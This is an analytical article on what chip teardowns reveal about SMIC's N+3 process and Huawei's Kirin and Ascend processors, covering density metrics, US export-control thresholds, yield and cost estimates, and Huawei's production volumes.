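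TechInsights' process-flow report goes further and offers a complete set of lithography masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each exposure, with the patterning technology used at each layer. An analyst reconstructs such a set by working backwards from the finished structure to a sequence of steps that could have produced it. The structure's dimensions rule out many sequences but may leave more than one. TechInsights may have evidence that SemiAnalysis lacked, and subscribers can examine it. Readers of the free page should treat the mask set as a reconstruction rather than a direct observation.

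Dick James of TechInsights points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV. A 7 nm chip from SMIC is therefore not evidence that SMIC has an EUV machine. James attributes the mistaken belief that 7 nm requires EUV to the prominence of the EUV ban. He expects multi-patterning to take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, with higher costs and lower yields.

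### Whether N+3 is a 5 nm process

Node names such as 7 nm and 5 nm do not correspond to any measurement on the die. Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the example of Intel's 22 nm process, whose gates were 26 nm long and whose fins were 8 nm wide. Analysts identify a process by comparing its dimensions with those of known processes. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* assigned the Kirin 9020 to SMIC's N+2 process because the chip's smallest features and wiring layers were consistent with it. The Kirin 9030 has shorter cells and more closely spaced gates and lower-layer wires, which indicate a new process, N+3. Its metal 3 pitch, its two thickest wiring layers and its ratio of three metal 1 wires to every two gates are the same as on N+2. These similarities suggest that SMIC developed N+3 from N+2 rather than from scratch.

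The 11 December announcement says that N+3 is "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The public measurements are consistent with this. Ahmad and Wagner estimate a density of 137.8 for a hypothetical N+4, which they consider on par with TSMC's 5 nm process. N+3's density is about 18% lower than that estimate.

A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". This does not strictly contradict the earlier statement, which is about dimensions rather than performance. But the earlier statement deserves more weight because it reports a comparison of measurements. The later one appears in a short promotional summary of a phone teardown, which gives no performance data and attributes the conclusion to the company's recent silicon findings.

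News coverage described the process both as close to 5 nm and as an improved 7 nm process. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* said below its headline that the process approaches 5 nm, but later concluded that it was most comparable to improved 7 nm processes. Tom's Hardware put "But not a 5nm-class node" under its headline.

The choice of metric can also make N+3 look more advanced than it is. Moore describes a proposal by Paolo Gargini, who chaired an industry roadmap, to replace node names with the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of transistor layers. The roadmap's forecast for 5 nm chips was a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. Multiplying the two pitches gives 1,728 nm² for that forecast and 1,853 nm² for N+3, a gap of only 7%. SMIC's very fine metal 0 reduces this product proportionally, but that layer mostly makes connections within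 a cell, and making it finer does not shrink the cell in proportion.

The claim that SMIC had overtaken Intel is based on the same layer. Ahmad and Wagner put it in their title, then called it true but "cherry picked". The 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm they report for Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use 18A. Intel's process can go down to 32 nm, but Intel chose looser, faster cells for that product. 18A also moves the power wiring to the back of the die, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires, so they don't need to be packed as tightly. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest version of 18A fits over 60% more transistors into the same area than N+3. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* repeated the comparison in its headline but rejected the idea that the tighter pitch made N+3 as competitive as 18A.

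### Speed and efficiency

A dense process does not necessarily produce a fast or efficient chip. Benchmarks can measure speed and power, but they test the process and the processor design together. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core, while using 1 W instead of 4.5 W. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the Kirin's disadvantage both to the N+3 process and to Huawei's core designs, which they consider several generations behind the newest designs.

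The effects of the process and the core design are hard to separate in the smaller cores. The middle and smallest cores both moved from N+2 to N+3 between the Kirin 9020 and the 9030. On integer work, the smallest core became 45% more efficient, while the middle core became 7% less efficient. On floating-point work, the middle core became 16% more efficient. A single figure for N+3's efficiency gain would hide these differences, some of which come from Huawei's changes to the cores. A better test would run the same core design on both processes at the same speeds, but Huawei doesn't sell a pair of chips that would allow this.

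### The stacked Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's next flagship processor makes density harder to compare. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026 in the Mate XT 2 folding phone, consists of two dies bonded face to face, a design Huawei calls LogicFolding. TechNode reported Huawei's claim that density had risen from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre without finer features. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) and TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* both describe the gain, which Huawei gives as 55%, as achieved at the same node.

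TechInsights appears not to have published a teardown of the Kirin 9050 Pro by early December 2026, but others have opened the chip. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reported that die photographs by Kurnal Insights show two dies of about 120.65 mm² each. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice the chip open. The upper die holds most of the computing circuits, and the lower die holds the cache and the input and output circuits. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

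Both articles assign the upper die to N+3 and the lower one to N+2. IT之家 attributes this to a social media commentator who had studied the photographs, and Bùi notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it. The assignment is plausible, but it is much less certain than the one for the Kirin 9030 because no pitches have been published for either die. Bùi also equates N+2 with TSMC's N6, whereas Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions put N+2 about 14% below N6.

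Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per mm² for the 9050 Pro counts the transistors in both layers but only the footprint of one. The average per layer is 119 million, less than the 155 million Huawei claims for the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei must also be using a different method from Bohr's, which gives 113.4 million for N+3. If Huawei's densities apply to the whole chip, the 9050 Pro has about 29 billion transistors on 241 mm² of silicon, and the Kirin 9030 Pro has about 22 billion on 140 mm². The 9050 Pro would then have about a third more transistors than the 9030 Pro but use 72% more silicon.

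The claimed 238 happens to match TechInsights' figure for Intel 18A, which is for a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner show that AMD's MI450X, which is also stacked, would reach a theoretical 460 in 2026 if counted Huawei's way, well above the 295 on Huawei's roadmap for 2031. Gargini's proposal accounts for stacking by listing the number of layers separately, though it would need further adjustment if the two layers came from different processes. The simplest solution is to measure each die separately and report the total silicon area alongside the footprint.

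### The legal thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, as it stood in August 2026, defines an "advanced-node" logic chip as one with a non-planar transistor architecture or a production node of 16/14 nm or less. Fins are a non-planar architecture, so one clear cross-section is enough to show that the Kirin 9030 meets the definition. The node test refers to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, but a chip with fins qualifies without it. US law therefore does not require anyone to decide whether N+3 is a 7 nm or a 5 nm process.

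Flash memory qualifies if it has at least 128 layers, which a laboratory can count in a cross-section. DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm²
- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 vertical connections through a die

A teardown can test all three. Ahmad and Wagner estimate the density of CXMT's memory in the Mate 80 Pro Max at about 0.3 gibibits (0.32 gigabits) per square millimetre, well above the limit. Their estimate would have to be about 60% too high for the memory to fall within it. Unlike the logic definition, the DRAM rule accounts for stacking by dividing the total capacity of the stacked dies in a package by the package's area.

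AI processors also have to stay below performance limits, which are harder to verify from the silicon. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that customers might misstate a chip's performance to the foundry making it. It favoured "verifiable technical metrics such as node" and transistor count. Once a chip is on sale, a laboratory can check its node but can usually only estimate its transistor count.

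The advanced-node definition also helps determine which Chinese factories may receive American equipment. A teardown can establish that SMIC makes advanced chips, but the die does not show which of SMIC's several factories made it.

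## Yield, volume, cost and equipment: what a teardown cannot show

Chipmakers test their dies and discard the ones that fail. Every processor that TechInsights buys inside a phone has therefore passed, whether SMIC rejected a tenth of its production or most of it. The laboratory can measure that processor to within a few nanometres, but the measurements don't show how many others SMIC scrapped. That number largely determines what each working chip costs and how many Huawei can get.

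### Yield and cost

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on a wafer at random. The share of dies that escape them is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The Kirin 9030's die covers about 140 mm², or 1.4 cm². About 449 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, not counting incomplete ones at the edge. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests a price of $10,000 per wafer, based on what Apple paid TSMC for 7 nm production. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so the three values below are assumptions.

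| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 390 | $26 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 223 | $45 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 111 | $90 |

A laboratory would find the same transistors and wire spacing in a good die from any of these wafers. A high cost would not necessarily stop production. Allen calculated for CSIS that $4.2 billion a year would pay for 35,000 wafers a month, the full 7 nm capacity SMIC planned for its most advanced factory. A government that wanted the chips badly enough could afford that.

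Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, so a yield figure for a phone processor does not apply to an AI processor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing supply, estimates that the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C are about 665 mm² each, and those in its successor, the Ascend 950, about 400 mm² each. With 0.5 defects per cm², the formula gives a yield below 4% for the larger die and about 14% for the smaller one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. Actual yields can be higher than the formula suggests, because designers can include spare cores and switch off faulty ones.

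TechInsights publishes work on cost and yield, but it has to model both. Its analysts can measure a die's area and count its layers, but they must assume a wafer price and a defect rate. *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, 2026), for example, uses SMIC's expected wafer capacity and the effect of die yield to estimate how much AI computing power China could produce. The lower yields that James expects without EUV are also an inference.

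The device offers some weak clues about yield, but none gives a percentage. The quadruple patterning that Ahmad and Wagner infer on N+3 suggests a harder process than TSMC's N6. They also report that the Kirin 9030's middle and smallest cores could not hold their rated top speeds, which may point to heat, power or stability problems. If Huawei sells a cheaper version of a chip with some cores disabled, it may be salvaging flawed dies or may simply want a cheaper product.

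Industry estimates of yield vary widely. In autumn 2023, Schleich and Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* that the yield could be as low as 15%, while industry sources told Allen, also at CSIS, that it was roughly 50%. TSMC's early 7 nm production had reached 76% in 2017. In November 2024, an unnamed person told Bloomberg that SMIC's 7 nm lines suffered from poor yield and reliability (Gao and Wu, 2024, *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product*). Tom's Hardware later reported a yield of about 20% for the AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei.

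Some of these figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because larger dies have lower yields at the same defect density. If Cambricon's die measured 600 mm², which is an assumption, a 20% yield would imply about 0.27 defects per cm². At that defect density, a die the size of the Kirin 9030's would have a 69% yield. It is therefore hard to judge a process from a yield figure without knowing the die area.

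### From a few samples to total output

If a laboratory bought three Ascend 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, up to 63% of Huawei's output could still contain SMIC dies, at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the phones' memory suppliers. Ten such samples would lower the limit to 26%, and 59 would bring it below 5%. These limits assume random, independent samples. In practice the samples are not random, and the two dies inside one processor do not count separately because they probably came from the same stock.

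Even a large random sample would give only shares, not totals. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) nevertheless cites TechInsights' work on the Kirin 9030 in reporting that SMIC had "officially achieved volume production". A phone on general sale does imply more than a few trial wafers, but the evidence for volume is the sale of the phone. The teardown adds only which process SMIC used.

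Sales figures are therefore a better guide. In October 2026 a Huawei executive announced that the company had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*). The market-research firm IDC ranked Huawei first in China's smartphone market in the second quarter of 2026, with a 22.6% share and shipments up 19.4% from a year earlier (Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026)).

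Huawei's total allows a rough test of yield. If every product contained a 140 mm² die, making 100 million of them over about 37 months would have required about 7,000 wafers a month at the best yield in the table, 12,000 at the middle one and 24,000 at the worst. A yield of 15% would have required 40,000, or about 30,000 if all the dies were as small as the Kirin 9000s. One industry source told Allen of CSIS in 2023 that SMIC was devoting about a third of its 35,000 monthly wafers to 7 nm, or roughly 12,000. SMIC has expanded since, but it also makes chips for other customers, so a yield of 15% throughout the period is hard to believe. The three yields in the table remain possible. The test is rough because Huawei did not break its total down by chip, and at least one of its Kirin products, the Qingyun laptop, used a processor from TSMC.

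Equipment purchases set a rough upper limit on wafer output. Chinese customs data analysed by the Financial Times showed imports of chipmaking machines rising from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen's CSIS paper also cites an independent analyst, T.P. Huang, who counted SMIC's legally acquired DUV machines and estimated that they could eventually support more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined. Counting machines does not show how SMIC divides its wafers between the two nodes or how many of the dies work.

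### How many Ascends Huawei can make

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend processors that year, but that the United States should not take "a false sense of security" from this (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later SemiAnalysis put the year's shipments at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025).

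This difference may arise partly because the two sides counted different processors. In an August 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as processors that Huawei could make "indigenously", whereas SemiAnalysis included processors with TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of those dies. Each 910C uses two dies and each 910B uses one, so their shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 imply roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Before packaging losses, TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC made some of the dies in those processors, but the shipment figures do not show how many.

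Beyond the difference in definitions, Patel and colleagues call the official number "significantly off the mark" and argue that SMIC was making dies faster than Huawei could find high-bandwidth memory to go with them. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Their yield figures, which they describe as conservative, are assumptions rather than measurements. Kessler presumably had access to intelligence, but he did not publish a method that anyone could check.

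For 2026, the median estimate from Epoch AI is 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI derives it from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a slower type of memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory

Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. The two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's own reported plan for the 950PR. The type of memory in that processor is partly a guess, based on its specifications and a purported photograph. A teardown could identify the memory, but it could not show whether Huawei will make 750,000 of the processors.

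This is far more than Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had expected. In September 2025 they predicted that there would be only enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for processors that use this memory is close to that. Most of the overall difference comes from the 950PR, which the shortage doesn't limit because it uses other memory. CFR, a New York think tank, had described 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and two million in 2026 as "very aggressive" assumptions, but Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is also 800,000.

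US officials have also used much higher numbers. According to a news report cited in a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China, when the administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, it considered an estimate that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. The administration had earlier testified that Huawei could make very few processors, but it cited a large number when it wanted to justify sales.

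The estimates agree more closely on computing power than on the number of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee figures from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that put Huawei at 1% to 2% of US production. Both comparisons rely on published specifications, which a laboratory can partly check by benchmarking a processor.

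The latest evidence on SMIC points to a shortage of advanced capacity but does not include an output figure. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC and its packagers need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, against about three months for comparable chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), but that total covers all of its processes. Its co-chief executive attributed the better-than-expected result to products such as power-management and controller chips, which foundries usually make on older processes.

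### Where SMIC's machines came from

TechInsights claimed in a 2022 headline that SMIC had reached 7 nm without Western equipment, and it repeated the claim the following year. Its *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* describes SMIC as "not having access to Western equipment and technologies". Taken literally, this is wrong, though "access" could mean permission to buy the newest machines, which the controls did restrict.

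Later evidence about the equipment came from people's accounts rather than analysis of the chip. In March 2024, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that SMIC had used machines from the US companies Applied Materials and Lam Research to make Huawei's 7 nm processor (Koc and Hawkins, 2024, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*). Bloomberg had already reported that ASML's equipment was involved. The sources' account fits what the industry knows about the Chinese alternatives. China's leading lithography company was several generations behind ASML, and experts told Allen of CSIS that Chinese suppliers together could provide less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs.

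SMIC could have bought much of this equipment legally. Some of Bloomberg's sources said it bought the American machines before the October 2022 restrictions. From December 2020, licence applications to supply SMIC faced a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" for production at 10 nm and below, and few machines met that description. Allen reports that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their 14 nm equipment for 7 nm production. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

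It is harder to establish whether SMIC also broke the law. One of Allen's sources called illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant" even after October 2022. Others insisted that nobody was diverting complete machines, and that third parties rather than US firms were diverting the parts. Settling this would require serial numbers, shipping records and service logs.

Huawei's statements about its supply chain need similar care. In September 2026 it claimed that its new phone processor contained no US-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). Even if true, the claim doesn't cover the machines SMIC used to make the chip.

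### Four readings of the Mate 60 Pro

In September 2023, TechInsights identified the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's flagship phone, as a 7 nm chip from SMIC. The phone's launch did not prove that SMIC was making the chip at a satisfactory yield. Liang, in *TechInsights confirms Huawei's SoC made by SMIC N+2 7nm node*, wrote for the trade publication DIGITIMES that SMIC had "obviously" overcome its yield problems in mass production. The inference had some basis, since a phone processor is harder to make than a Bitcoin-mining chip and Huawei was unlikely to build its flagship around a part it could not get in quantity. Huawei's later shipments support Liang on volume. But the same article points out that Huawei, with no other source of advanced chips, might not care what they cost, in which case it could have launched the phone despite a poor yield.

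Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took the opposite view. Three weeks after the phone went on sale, she told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale" (Toh, in *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*). Her department could draw on licence applications and intelligence that outsiders lacked. In January 2024, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, similarly told Bloomberg that without EUV "the yield is going to kill you". He knew which lithography machines his company had sold to China, but he also had a commercial reason to stress the importance of EUV.

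However, a lack of evidence counts against large-scale production only if such production would have left evidence by then, and three weeks was very little time. Others restated her claim more strongly. The Washington Examiner's headline, *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023), changed "no evidence that they can" into "cannot". Schleich and Reinsch of CSIS wrote that she had "confirmed" signs that the controls were limiting China's output, and they suggested that phones with the chip might remain a small fraction of Huawei's range. Huawei's claim of 100 million products makes that forecast look wrong. A version of Raimondo's point has held up better for AI processors, where Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's.

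The United States had explicitly tried to keep SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm, and a single genuine 7 nm processor was enough to show that the effort had failed, whatever the yield. Chinese state media went further, declaring that the phone showed "how ineffective" US sanctions had been. This broader claim ignored the damage the controls had done to Huawei, which sold 240 million phones in 2019 and told investors in early 2023 that it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

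Allen argues in his CSIS paper that progress under export controls shows that the controls have not achieved everything they were meant to, but not that they are strategically useless. Judging whether they are useless requires an estimate of how far SMIC would have got without them. Allen notes that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, which means much of the development came before the October 2022 rules. The phone was therefore a better test of the earlier, leakier restrictions than of the later ones.

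A critic could object that this reasoning lets defenders of the controls dismiss any bad news, since they can always say that China would have done better without the controls. Allen partly answers this by insisting that the government work out how it would know whether the controls are succeeding. SMIC's monthly wafer output, its yield and the cost of its chips would be good measures, but a teardown provides none of them.
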